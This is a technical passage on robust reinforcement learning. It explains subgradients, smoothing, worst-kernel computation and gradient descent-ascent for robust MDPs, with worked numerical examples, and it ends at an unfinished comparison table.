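In a finite problem, the worst-case cost Φ is the maximum of a set of smooth functions of the policy, one for each kernel in the uncertainty set. It has a kink where the worst kernel changes and the two kernels' costs have different slopes. The worst-case return is −Φ, so it has kinks at the same policies. Gradient methods can still be used, but they need a substitute for the gradient and another way to measure progress. The alternative is to change the problem slightly to remove the kinks.

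### Where the worst environment changes

In the home-state example, if the agent takes the first action with probability x, the worst-case chance of reaching the bad state on a single visit is

f(x) = max(1 − x, x).

The slope of f is −1 to the left of x = 1/2, where one arrangement of the actions is worse, and +1 to the right, where the other is. At x = 1/2 the two arrangements are equally bad, and f has no single slope. In minimax problems the best policy often sits on a kink, as it does here, because lowering the highest cost often works only until another kernel's cost is just as high. But the courier's worst-case cost has no kink, because the worst slip probability is 0.6 however often the van takes the bridge.

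With a fixed step size, x oscillates here as it does on |x|. Starting from 0.45 with a step size of 0.1, x jumps between 0.45 and 0.55, and the worst case stays at 0.55, although 0.5 is possible. On a smooth function, the slope shrinks near an interior minimum, so the steps shrink too. Here the slope has size 1 at both x = 0.51 and x = 0.9, so the step size has to be small from the start or decrease over time.

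### Danskin's theorem

The substitute for the gradient is the subgradient. A vector g is a subgradient of Φ at π if

Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π) + g · (π′ − π)

for all nearby policies π′, up to an error that is negligible compared with the distance |π′ − π|. Convex analysis uses a stricter definition, which allows no error and covers distant points as well. This is why Wang and colleagues can write that Φ, not being convex, has no subgradient, and then use the looser kind in their proofs.

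Danskin's theorem identifies the subgradients of a maximum. In the form that Kitamura and colleagues prove for robust MDPs,

∂Φ(π) = the convex hull of { ∇J(π, p) : p is a worst kernel for π },

where ∂Φ(π) is the set of subgradients, ∇ is the gradient in the policy, and the convex hull contains all weighted averages. If the costs are uncertain too, the average runs over all worst pairs of costs and kernel. At x = 1/2 in the example, the two slopes are −1 and +1, so every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Zero is among them, which makes one half a stationary point.

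Where the worst kernel is unique, Φ has an ordinary gradient, which is the policy gradient d(s) q(s, a)/(1 − γ) for that kernel. The adversary's choice may change as the policy moves, but the formula has no term for this change because the adversary was already doing as much damage as possible, so adjusting its choice gains only a second-order amount.

However, both d and q must come from the worst kernel. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier method by Russel and colleagues used the action values of the ordinary problem instead. They attribute this to ignoring the worst kernel's dependence on the policy. By Danskin's theorem, ignoring that dependence causes no first-order error, but using the wrong action values does.

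The theorem leads directly to an algorithm, projected subgradient descent. At each step, the algorithm finds a worst kernel for the current policy, computes the policy gradient for that kernel, and moves the policy in the opposite direction. If the resulting probabilities are invalid, it replaces them with the nearest valid policy. The algorithm needs only some way of finding a worst kernel, so the set of kernels doesn't have to be rectangular.

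A subgradient step can raise the cost even when another direction would lower it, unlike a small gradient step on a smooth function. Take f(x, y) = 2|x| + y at x = 0, where (2, 1) is a subgradient. A step of size η against it lowers y by η but raises 2|x| by 4η, so f rises by 3η, whereas decreasing y alone would have lowered f. Guarantees for the method therefore apply to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one.

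### Weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

Φ is not convex, but it is close enough for much of the theory of convex functions to carry over. A function f is ω-weakly convex if

f(x) + (ω/2)|x|²

is convex. Any ℓ-smooth function is ℓ-weakly convex, because the added term outweighs its downward curvature. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ inherits the constant from J, namely 2γA/(1 − γ)³. Kitamura and colleagues drop the γ and use the slightly larger ω = 2A/(1 − γ)³. Adding a multiple of |π|² to make each J convex is also how they extend Danskin's theorem, whose original version covers only convex functions.

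A weakly convex function can have kinks that point downward, like the one in |x| at zero, but not kinks that point upward, like the one in −|x|. Adding a multiple of x² to −|x|, no matter how large, leaves the peak at zero, so the sum is never convex.

That leaves the problem of measuring progress when the subgradient has size 1 right up to the minimum. The Moreau envelope solves it. For a parameter ν > 0, the envelope of f at x is

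M(x) = min over y of [ f(y) + |x − y|²/(2ν) ].

The minimising y is the proximal point x̂, which balances a low value of f against distance from x. If ν is below 1/ω, the quadratic term outweighs any downward curvature in f, so x̂ is unique and M is differentiable, with gradient (x − x̂)/ν.

For f(x) = max(1 − x, x) and ν = 0.1, the proximal point of any x within 0.1 of the middle is exactly 1/2. From further away it is 0.1 closer to the middle than x is. The envelope is a parabola near the middle,

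M(x) = 0.5 + 5(x − 1/2)²,

and runs 0.05 below f elsewhere. Its slope is 1 at x = 0.9 but only 0.1 at x = 0.51, and it reaches zero at one half. The envelope thus registers an approach to the minimum that the subgradients of f do not reveal.

A small envelope gradient means that a nearly stationary point, x̂, is close to x. The distance from x to x̂ is ν times the length of that gradient. Because x̂ minimises f plus the quadratic term, f has a subgradient at x̂ that cancels the quadratic term's gradient. This subgradient has length |x − x̂|/ν, the same as the envelope's gradient. When x is a policy, the minimisation runs over valid policies only, and "stationary" means that no permitted change lowers the cost to first order. f may still have large subgradients at the original policy, as happens at x = 0.51.

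### How many steps does this take?

Kitamura and colleagues apply a general theorem by Davis and Drusvyatskiy to robust MDPs. After T steps of size 1/√T, with ν = 1/(2ω), at least one of the policies has an envelope gradient of length at most

T^(−1/4) × √( 4/(1 − γ) + 4A²/(1 − γ)⁷ ).

Of the seven factors of 1/(1 − γ), three come from the weak-convexity constant and four from the square of the Lipschitz constant, which multiplies it. The bound scales as the number of steps to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

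With two actions and γ = 0.9, the square root is about 12,649. Guaranteeing a gradient of length 1 takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ (12,649⁴) steps, or about 800 years at a million steps per second. A length of 1 is a reasonable target because subgradients in such a problem can be as long as 141, and it puts the policy within 1/8,000 of a nearly stationary one. Whether a nearly stationary policy is also nearly optimal depends on the uncertainty set.

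Much of this figure is due to the choice of step size. Rescaling the costs in the same theorem gives a bound for any constant step size η:

(length of the envelope gradient)² ≤ 4/[(1 − γ)ηT] + 4A²η/(1 − γ)⁷.

The first term shrinks as the method moves farther, and the second accounts for the oscillation that a fixed step size causes. With η = 1/√T, the second term is four million times the first. Setting η to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ balances them. The guarantee then requires 2.6 × 10¹⁰ steps, a millionth of the earlier number, which would take about seven hours at the same speed.

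Even that is a bound for the worst problem the theorem covers. The complete home-state problem also has two actions and γ = 0.9, and its worst-case cost is 4.74 times max(1 − x, x). Each step moves x by 2.37η. Starting from a policy that always takes the first action, with η = 0.000075, the method reaches an envelope gradient of length 1 within about 2,800 steps. The bound assumes the steepest slopes and the strongest curvature at the same time, while this problem has modest slopes and no curvature apart from the kink. The bound guarantees that the method cannot stall forever away from stationary points, but it is not useful for deciding how many steps to run.

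### Smoothing the maximum

Instead of working around the kinks, one can round them off. The usual tool is the LogSumExp function, which replaces the highest of n costs J₁, …, Jₙ with

τ log[ exp(J₁/τ) + … + exp(Jₙ/τ) ].

The largest cost dominates the sum when τ is small. In the two-arrangement example with τ = 0.1, the smoothed worst case is

0.1 log[ exp(10x) + exp(10(1 − x)) ].

The smoothed function has slope tanh(10x − 5), which rises gradually from nearly −1 to nearly +1. The slope changes fastest at one half, at a rate of 10, so the function is 10-smooth and a step size of 0.1 is safe. With that step size, x previously bounced between 0.45 and 0.55. Now it moves from 0.45 to 0.496, and after one more step it is within 0.00001 of one half. The smoothed value is always too high, by at most 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069, and the error is largest at the tie.

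For n kernels, the error is at most τ log n, and the smoothness constant can be as large as ℓ + L²/τ, where ℓ and L are the smoothness and Lipschitz constants of J in the policy. Halving τ halves the error bound but doubles the L²/τ term, which requires smaller steps.

A weighted version can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimates it. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, study games in which the adversary takes its own action at every step. When those actions are continuous, no algorithm can compare them all, so the researchers weight each exponential by the probability that the adversary's current policy gives to that action, which lets them sample actions instead. The error is at most τ|log w|, where w is the weight of the worst action.

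With two equal weights and τ = 0.1, the largest possible error is again 0.069, but it now occurs far from the tie. If the adversary's policy gives the worst action a weight of only 0.01, the value may be 0.46 too low. The plain version is safer for someone who wants a guarantee, because its value remains an upper bound on the worst case.

### Contaminated kernels

Wang and Zou use plain LogSumExp to get a convergence rate for one particular uncertainty set. In their contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel p̂ with probability 1 − R, and with probability R the adversary may send the agent anywhere:

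𝒫(s, a) = { (1 − R) p̂(· | s, a) + R w : w is any distribution over next states }.

The worst choice of w is obvious, namely the state with the highest value. The worst-case expected future value is therefore

(1 − R) × (the average of v under p̂) + R × (the maximum of v).

Φ has a gradient at almost every policy, and kinks can occur only where two states tie for the highest value. Wang and Zou show that subgradient steps converge to the best policy if the step sizes shrink at a suitable pace, but they give no rate. To get a rate, they replace the maximum of v with a LogSumExp over states, writing σ for 1/τ. The adversary then in effect spreads its share R over all states in proportion to exp(σv(s)). They use LogSumExp instead of the more familiar softmax average because repeated value updates with LogSumExp always converge to a single value function, while updates with the softmax average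 might not.

The smoothed cost is too high by at most γR log S/[(1 − γ)σ], and its smoothness constant grows in proportion to σ. To come within a fixed multiple of ε of the best worst-case cost, Wang and Zou choose σ proportional to 1/ε. Gradient descent on the smoothed cost takes a number of steps proportional to the smoothness constant divided by ε², so the total is of order ε^(−3). Halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 8, compared with 16 under Kitamura and colleagues' bound for subgradient descent, which also applies to this set. Wang and Zou compare their rate with ε^(−2) for ordinary policy gradient, and Kitamura and colleagues cite a later analysis that improves the ordinary rate to ε^(−1).

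Wang and Zou also ran the smoothed method on a randomly generated problem with 12 states and six actions. It did poorly with σ = 1, and as they raised σ, its results approached those of the unsmoothed subgradient method. Smoothing makes the method easier to analyse, but it did not improve the results in this test.

A year later, Wang and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a robust MDP with a contamination set is an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The adversary adds γR times the maximum of v to the future cost. This amount is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The robust agent therefore plans as if the nominal kernel were correct and the discount factor were γ(1 − R), which is 0.81 when γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1.

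The objection is right about the best policy. Writing J′ and v′ for the ordinary cost and value with the smaller discount factor, one can solve for the worst-case cost of any policy:

Φ(π) = J′(π) + [γR/(1 − γ)] × (the maximum of v′ over states).

Only the second term has kinks. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that minimises v′ in every state at once, and this policy minimises both terms. We can therefore find it by minimising J′, which is smooth and has better constants. With four actions, the smoothness constant with respect to the policy falls from 7,200 to about 940.

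If some transitions are better known than others, R may differ between actions. The adversary's contribution then depends on the action, and the argument for the equivalence fails. It can also fail when policies are restricted to a class such as small neural networks, because the class may contain no policy that is best in every state. But Wang and Zou prove their rate for a constant R and unrestricted policies, where the shortcut works, so their proof is more useful as a demonstration of smoothing than as a way to solve these problems.

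### Penalising the adversary

Another way to remove the kinks is to penalize the adversary for straying from the nominal kernel. The penalty can break ties so that the adversary has only one best choice for every policy, and by Danskin's theorem Φ then has a gradient everywhere. LogSumExp smooths in the same way. It equals the highest total of average cost and bonus that an adversary can achieve by choosing among the n kernels at random, where the bonus is τ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures how evenly the adversary spreads the probabilities.

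Kitamura and colleagues describe a version that works on the transitions directly. At each step, the adversary pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its kernel and the nominal one, added up over all actions in the current state. If it may otherwise choose any distribution, its unique best choice is

p(s′ | s, a) proportional to p̂(s′ | s, a) × exp( π(a | s) γv(s′)/τ ),

where v is the value under that same worst kernel. Expensive next states become more likely, and more so for actions that the policy takes often. An action that the policy never takes keeps its nominal transitions, because changing them would incur the penalty and gain nothing.

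In the L1 example, the three next states have discounted future costs of 0, 1 and 5. If the policy always takes the action that leads to them, the probability of the worst next state rises from 0.10 to 0.22 with τ = 5, and to 0.92 with τ = 1. The parameter τ now controls how much probability shifts to the worst next state, as the size of the uncertainty set did before.

The other penalty that Kitamura and colleagues discuss is a squared distance. The adversary maximises

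J(π, p) − (τ/2)|p − p̂|²

over a convex set of kernels. If τ exceeds the smoothness constant of J in the kernel, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in J, and the worst kernel is unique. This works even for sets that are not rectangular.

However, the constants suggest that such a penalty may be very severe. With four actions, 100 states and γ = 0.9, the smoothness constant in the kernel is 180,000. Setting τ to twice that makes the penalised worst-case cost smooth in the policy with a constant of about 15,000, about double the value for a fixed kernel. But J changes by at most 2,000 per unit of distance in the kernel, so the adversary never moves further than 2,000/360,000, or about 0.006, from p̂. For a single state and action, that means shifting less than half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another. A smaller τ may be enough in a particular problem, but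 the general argument guarantees a unique worst kernel only by restricting the adversary to very small changes.

Φ(π) is an upper bound on the cost under every kernel in the set, but the cost under a kernel p may exceed the penalised value by up to (τ/2)|p − p̂|². The penalised guarantee is therefore tight near the nominal kernel and weakens with distance, which suits an engineer who trusts the estimate but not one who considers every kernel in the set equally plausible.

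## How is the worst environment found for a given policy?

Projected subgradient descent needs a worst kernel for every policy it reaches. The difficulty of this inner problem depends mostly on the shape of the uncertainty set.

If 𝒫 is a short list, trying every kernel is enough. With the policy and the kernel both fixed, the values v(s) solve S linear equations, one for each state. For 20 candidate kernels, this means solving 20 systems and keeping the kernel with the highest cost. Enumeration is impractical when 𝒫 is defined implicitly, for example by a set of possible next-state distributions for each state-action pair. If each pair has two possible distributions, chosen independently, a problem with ten states and four actions has 2⁴⁰ kernels, about a trillion.

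### Why general sets are hard

According to Kitamura and colleagues, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that computing Φ(π) over a general set is NP-hard, even approximately. The problem is hard because the probability of a path through several uncertain transitions is the product of their unknown probabilities, so J is not concave in p and can have many separate peaks.

Computing a policy's worst-case expected cost can be NP-hard, even when the environment makes only two random draws. Suppose the environment draws two nodes of a network, one after the other, both from a distribution w that the adversary picks, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 if a link joins them. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the highest possible expected cost is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. The adversary achieves this by spreading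 w evenly over that clique, because the two draws then differ with probability 1 − 1/k. Computing the worst-case cost therefore also gives the size of the largest clique, and finding that size is a classic NP-hard problem.

The set in this example is convex, since w can be any distribution. It is not rectangular, because the second draw must use the same w whichever node came first. With a rectangular set, the adversary could pick a separate second distribution for each first node, so it would always move to a linked node and the problem would be trivial.

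### The robust Bellman operator

For rectangular sets, dynamic programming solves the inner problem. Let v be any guess at the worst-case value of each state. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator 𝒯 turns it into a new guess:

(𝒯v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the last sum runs over next states s′. The square bracket is the cost of landing in s′, the same quantity as in the kernel gradient. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum moves in front of the sum over actions, because the adversary has to choose the transitions of all the actions in s together.

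This run of the home-state example uses γ = 0.9, an agent that picks the first action with probability 0.7, and an initial guess of zero for every state. After one sweep through the states, the bad state has a value of 1 and the other two are still at 0. In the second sweep, the adversary compares the two arrangements and chooses the one in which the first action leads to the bad state, so home gets a value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The adversary makes the same choice in every later sweep. Home's value rises every second sweep, to 1.14, then 1.55, and converges to 3.32.

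The sweeps converge because 𝒯 is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, then for any fixed p the two averages in the formula differ by at most γδ, and so do their maxima over p. 𝒯 leaves a single function v* unchanged, so each sweep reduces the largest difference between a guess and v* in any state to at most γ times its previous value.

This v* is the worst-case value. The maximising distributions from all the states form one kernel, which belongs to 𝒫 because the set is rectangular, and its values satisfy the same equation as v*. No other kernel in 𝒫 can give a higher cost, because 𝒯 already takes the highest cost in every state. If the set is not rectangular, the combined kernel may lie outside it, and v* is only an upper bound on the worst-case value. For the warehouse robot, the bound would be 1.6 when the true worst case is 1.

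Each sweep involves solving many small maximisation problems, one per state-action pair if the set is sa-rectangular and one per state if it is s-rectangular. An r-rectangular set requires only r of them if costs depend only on the current state and action, because the worst choice of a factor is the same wherever that factor appears. A general-purpose solver can handle each problem, but some common sets have a formula for the solution.

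### Closed forms for norm balls

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive such a formula for sets that surround a nominal kernel p̂ with a ball in some norm. With their rewards converted to costs, and with costs that depend only on the current state and action, the worst kernel in the sa-rectangular case is

p(· | s, a) = p̂(· | s, a) + b(s, a) u.

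Here b(s, a) is the radius of the ball, and u is a vector over next states with norm 1 whose entries sum to zero. Its entries are positive for next states that are worse for the agent and negative for better ones. Because u is the same for every s and a, the adversary pushes all transitions in the same direction, and only the distance differs.

In the L1 norm, u is +1/2 at the state with the highest future cost, −1/2 at the state with the lowest, and zero elsewhere. This is why a radius of 0.2 let the adversary move 0.1 of probability in the earlier example, where the future costs were 0, 1 and 5. In the Euclidean norm, u is the list of future costs minus their average, scaled to length 1. In the same example, a Euclidean radius of 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.65, 0.17 and 0.18, which raises the expected cost from 0.7 to 1.07.

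The maximisation then reduces to adding γb(s, a)κ(v) to the nominal cost, where κ(v) measures the spread of the values. For the L1 norm, κ(v) is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. In the s-rectangular case, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state and uses more of it on the actions that the policy takes often. With a Euclidean ball and two actions, choosing each action with equal probability reduces the added cost by 29 per cent compared with always taking the same action, which helps explain why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise.

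The shared direction also saves work when the policy gradient needs the visit frequencies d under the worst kernel. The worst transition matrix differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix (a column times a row), so a standard linear-algebra identity can convert the nominal frequencies into the new ones. On randomly generated problems with L1 balls, Kumar and colleagues found that a robust policy update took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. With a linear-programming solver in place of the formula, the robust update took 326 times as long as an ordinary one for ten states and 925 times as long for 500 states in the sa-rectangular case. In the s-rectangular case, the factor grew from 77 to 5,343. The tests measured only running time, not policy quality.

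However, the formula ignores the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. The best state for the agent in the whole problem is often unreachable in a single step from its current state, so its nominal probability is zero and the formula makes it negative. Kumar and colleagues accept this, and concede that their larger set may contain absurd models and lead to overly cautious policies.

An sa-rectangular ball changes the best policy only if the radii differ across state-action pairs or a probability reaches its limit at zero. Otherwise, the adversary penalizes every action by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so the nominal policy is also the best robust policy, as it was for the contamination set.

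### Gradient ascent on the kernel

The alternative to dynamic programming is to improve the kernel in small steps, as a policy gradient method improves the policy. Wang and colleagues proposed projected gradient ascent for the inner problem in 2023. Starting from some kernel in 𝒫, such as the nominal one, it repeats four steps:

1. Solve the linear equations for the values v and the visit frequencies d under the current kernel.
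2. Compute the kernel gradient from v and d.
3. Add η times the gradient to the kernel, where η is the step size.
4. Replace the result with the nearest kernel in 𝒫.

For a rectangular set, the last step splits into separate problems for each state or state-action pair. The method returns the most costly kernel it has visited. (The published pseudocode returns the least costly one, which must be a misprint.)

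The L1 example shows how the method works on one state-action pair. If the future costs are held at 0, 1 and 5, and the step size times the visit frequency is 0.02, the first step adds 0, 0.02 and 0.1 to the three probabilities. The projection then subtracts 0.04 from each so that they sum to 1. This gives 0.66, 0.18 and 0.16, with an expected cost of 0.98. The second step reaches the boundary of the ball and raises the expected cost to 1.17. The method takes three more steps along the boundary to reach the worst distribution, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which has an expected cost of 1.2, while a Bellman sweep reaches it in one step.

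### Gradient dominance

Since J is not concave in the kernel, gradient ascent might be expected to stall on a minor peak. Over a convex rectangular set it does not, because of a property called gradient dominance: the gap to the optimum is at most a constant times a measure of the gradient. Where the gradient offers no further improvement, there is no gap. In the form that Wang and colleagues prove, with p* for a worst kernel,

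J(π, p*) − J(π, p) ≤ [D/(1 − γ)] × max over p̄ in 𝒫 of (p̄ − p) · ∇J(π, p),

where ∇ is now the gradient in the kernel. The maximum on the right is the most that the adversary could gain from any move within the set if J were a straight line.

The distribution mismatch coefficient D is the largest value of d(s)/ρ(s) over all states, policies and kernels, where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of ten states, D is at most 10, because d(s) cannot exceed 1. If one state has a starting probability of 0.001, D can be as high as 1,000.

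The reason for the property is easiest to see from an identity in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues:

J(π, p*) − J(π, p) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ d*(s) g(s).

The local gain g(s) is the increase in expected landing cost when p* replaces p for one step from s, with v computed under p. The weight d*(s) is the visit frequency of s under p*. The gradient term in the inequality is a sum of the same form, but it weights each state by d(s), the visit frequency under the current kernel p.

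Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the transitions with the best local gain in every state at once. None of these gains is negative, since keeping the current transitions gives zero. The two sums therefore differ by at most a factor of the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s). This ratio is at most D/(1 − γ), because the first time step alone contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s) to d(s). Convexity keeps the line segment from p to a better kernel p̄ inside the uncertainty set, so the adversary can take small steps toward p̄.

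Without rectangularity the property can fail. Suppose the network from the clique example consists of a linked pair of nodes and a separate triangle. If w is split evenly over the pair, the expected cost is 1/2 and every small change to w lowers it, so gradient ascent started there makes no progress. The worst case is 2/3, with w split evenly over the triangle.

The property can also fail if some state has a starting probability of zero. Suppose the agent starts in state A, which costs 0.5 per step, and stays there forever. With γ = 0.9, the total cost is 5. The adversary could raise it to 8.6 by sending the agent to state B and from there to a state that costs 1 at every step. But B currently leads to a harmless state, so gradient ascent is stuck: sending the agent to B would lower the cost, and changing where B leads has no effect while the agent never goes there. If the agent starts in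 B with even a small probability, the gradient there is positive, so the adversary first makes B lead to the costly state and then redirects the agent from A to B. Bellman sweeps avoid the problem because they update every state, visited or not.

### How many steps?

Wang and colleagues combine gradient dominance with smoothness to show that projected gradient ascent comes within ε of the worst-case cost after

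32γS³AD² / [(1 − γ)⁶ε²]

steps. With ten states, four actions, D = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, or 36 years at a million steps per second. The smaller smoothness constant for the kernel would lower the figure by a factor of ten, which hardly helps. For Bellman sweeps, an initial guess of zero is wrong by at most 10, and 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, so 44 sweeps are enough.

Much of this difference comes from the step size and the visit frequencies. Projected gradient ascent barely changes the transitions out of rarely visited states, because their gradient is small, and the smoothness constant forces small steps everywhere. Transition mirror ascent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper, removes both obstacles. For each state-action pair, it picks the distribution p in 𝒫(s, a) that maximises

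η Σ p(s′) [c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)] − B(p, p_old),

where B measures the distance from the previous distribution. The visit frequency has disappeared because the method weights the distance by the same frequency, so the two cancel. If B is half the squared Euclidean distance, the update is a projected gradient step without the frequency. If B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the set's limits are not in the way, the update multiplies each probability by exp(η × landing cost) and rescales the total to 1.

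No update lowers J, however large η is. The change in J is again a weighted sum of local gains, by a companion to the identity above, and mirror ascent makes each gain zero or positive. With a suitable constant step size, the method needs at most (D + 1)/[(1 − γ)²ε] updates. If the step size instead grows by a fixed percentage at each update (about 1 per cent in this example), the error bound is multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)/D each time, which is a linear rate.

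| Method | Guaranteed to reach an error of 0.1 within |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ steps |
| Mirror ascent, constant step size | 11,000 updates |
| Mirror ascent, unlimited step size | 459 updates |
| Robust Bellman sweeps | 44 sweeps |

Wang and colleagues point out that the bound for a constant step size does not explicitly depend on the number of states or actions. However, it does depend on D, which can be as large as the number of states, S, even when all starting states are equally likely.

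With an unlimited step size, the distance term drops out and each update selects the same kernel as a Bellman sweep would. Mirror ascent then computes the exact values under the new kernel before the next update, which a Bellman sweep does not do. This extra step can only help the adversary, so each update also multiplies the error by at most γ, and 44 updates suffice here too. The figure of 459 is higher only because the analysis behind it is looser.

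### Kernels with a few parameters

For a small problem with a rectangular set, then, there is little reason to prefer gradients to Bellman sweeps. Their advantage is that they still work when nobody can sweep through all the states, or when the adversary controls a few parameters that affect many states at once. With 10,000 states and four actions, a kernel has 400 million entries. Wang and colleagues replace this table with a formula, the exponential tilt:

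p(s′ | s, a) proportional to p̂(s′ | s, a) × exp( θ · φ(s′) / λ(s, a) ).

The vector φ(s′) lists features of the next state, such as the stock level in a warehouse. The adversary chooses the weights θ, which determine which features make a state more likely, and the positive numbers λ, which determine how strongly the tilt affects each state-action pair. The user limits how far θ and λ can be from a central estimate.

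When the uncertainty set is a Kullback–Leibler ball around each nominal distribution, the worst kernel is exactly a tilt of this form, with the value of s′ in place of θ · φ(s′). The approximation is therefore to describe the values by a few features. Unlike the closed form for norm balls, the tilt always produces valid probabilities and never makes an impossible transition possible.

In the 2023 version, every state-action pair has its own λ, so this example has 40,000 numbers to choose. The 2024 version computes λ from features as well, so a few dozen parameters can be enough.

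The adversary can estimate the gradient in these parameters from simulated runs alone. In each run, it records every transition and the discounted cost that follows it. It then changes the parameters in the direction that makes the transitions before high costs more likely, which is the derivative of log p(s′ | s, a), known as the score. For the tilt, the score in θᵢ is

[ φᵢ(s′) − the average of φᵢ under p ] / λ(s, a).

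The weight θᵢ increases if high costs tend to follow arrivals in states with an above-average amount of feature i. The method needs a simulator that can run with the altered kernel, because data from the real environment come only from the true kernel.

Sampling noise is the main practical weakness. On the courier's icy bridge, the expected cost of a crossing is the slip probability q, so its slope in q is 1. The estimate from a single crossing is 1/q if the van slips and 0 if it doesn't. This estimate is correct on average, but its variance is 1/q − 1. At q = 0.2, about 400 simulated crossings give the slope with a standard error of 0.1. At q = 0.001, the same precision takes about 100,000 crossings, and rare disasters like this are what the adversary is looking for. Subtracting a typical cost from each outcome reduces the noise in many problems, but it does little for events this rare.

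Sharing θ across all states also removes the method's global guarantee, because the set of kernels is no longer rectangular and the argument for gradient dominance no longer holds. For the sampled version, Wang and colleagues claim only convergence to a local optimum, under standard conditions.

### Searching sets that are not rectangular

A random search can escape from a local optimum. Li, Kuhn and Sutter proposed one in 2023 that uses projected Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise. Each step moves the kernel from p to the nearest point in 𝒫 to

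p + η∇J(π, p) + √(2ητ) z,

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. With small steps, the search eventually visits kernels with a frequency close to proportional to exp(J(π, p)/τ). At a low temperature, it therefore spends most of its time near the worst kernel, wherever it started. As Wang and colleagues report, the method has a convergence guarantee that does not require rectangularity.

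However, convergence can take very long. In the network with a pair and a triangle, every path from the local peak at 1/2 to the global one at 2/3 passes through a point where the expected cost is at most 2/7. The search has to cross this dip of 0.21 by chance, and the typical waiting time grows like exp(0.21/τ), which is about 45,000 at τ = 0.02 and about two billion at τ = 0.01. Since the inner problem is NP-hard, a short running time probably can't be proved for every set.

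Faster methods have to exploit the structure of a particular set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a single norm ball around the entire kernel, so the adversary has one budget to divide among all the states. Such a ball is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget. The worst kernel is again a rank-one change to the nominal one, and the paper gives an iterative algorithm to find it. The number of iterations is proportional to the number of correct digits required, as it is for Bellman sweeps.

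This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns sets of arbitrary shape. But as in the rectangular case, a rank-one change can make some entries of the resulting kernel negative when the budget is large compared with the nominal probabilities.

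## How are the policy and the environment updated together?

A double-loop method has to solve the inner problem again before every policy step, because a new policy may have a different worst kernel. Each step of a single-loop method takes much less computation, but the policy and the adversary can keep changing in response to each other without converging.

### Why simultaneous steps spiral outwards

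The simplest single-loop method is gradient descent-ascent, in which the policy steps down its gradient while the adversary steps up its own. The standard example of its failure is f(x, y) = xy, where x minimises, y maximises and the solution is x = y = 0. With step size η, the updates are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring both and adding them gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1 per cent a step, so the distance is 1.64 times larger after 100 steps. The point spirals away from the solution because each player reacts to the other's previous position. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

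The home-state problem contains this very game. Let the adversary mix the two arrangements, so that the first action leads to the bad state with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, the cost for γ = 0.9 is

J(x, q) = 2.37 + 9.47 (x − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral stops growing when it reaches these limits. The policy then keeps swinging from one action to the other and never settles on choosing between them by coin toss.

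The order of the updates also matters. If the adversary reacts to the new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. The point then circles at a nearly fixed distance from the origin, which is better than spiralling outwards, but it never converges.

### Ways to stop the cycling

According to Wang and colleagues, the most common remedy is to give the two players step sizes on different scales. It works when the adversary has a single best response that it can track. Take

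f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

For a given x, the adversary's best choice is y = 2x, which makes the worst-case cost x². If both players use a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution eventually grows by about 6 per cent a step. If the step size for x is reduced to 0.01 while y's stays at 0.1, y can keep up with x, and the distance shrinks by 4 per cent a step. This remedy fails when the cost is xy, because the adversary's best response jumps from one extreme to the other as x changes sign. The point (x, y) then spirals outwards for any two positive step sizes.

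Extra-gradient steps, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, do converge on xy. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from the original point, so each player reacts to where the other is heading. With η = 0.1, the squared distance to the saddle point now shrinks by about 1 per cent a step.

Another option is to keep the updates unchanged and average the points they visit. The points circle the solution, so their average lies near it. This works only while the spiral is small. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the average is 1.4 times as far from the solution as the starting point. A longer run needs a smaller step size.

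Averaging is also risky for policies, because J is not convex. Suppose a driver can reach the destination by taking the coast road and turning left at its end, or by taking the inland road and turning right. One policy takes the coast road and would turn left at the end of either road, while another takes the inland road and would turn right at the end of either. Both reach the destination, but a policy that averages their action probabilities turns the wrong way half the time.

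The last remedy adds quadratic terms that tie each player to an anchor, a slowly moving copy of its own position. For xy the modified function is

xy + (r/2)(x − x̄)² − (r/2)(y − ȳ)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the anchors. After every step, each anchor moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its player. The quadratic terms damp the rotation, and because the anchors move, they do not shift the solution.

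The table compares the methods on xy after 100 steps of size 0.1 from a starting distance of 1. The last row uses r = 1 and anchors that move a tenth of the way at each step.

| Method | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|
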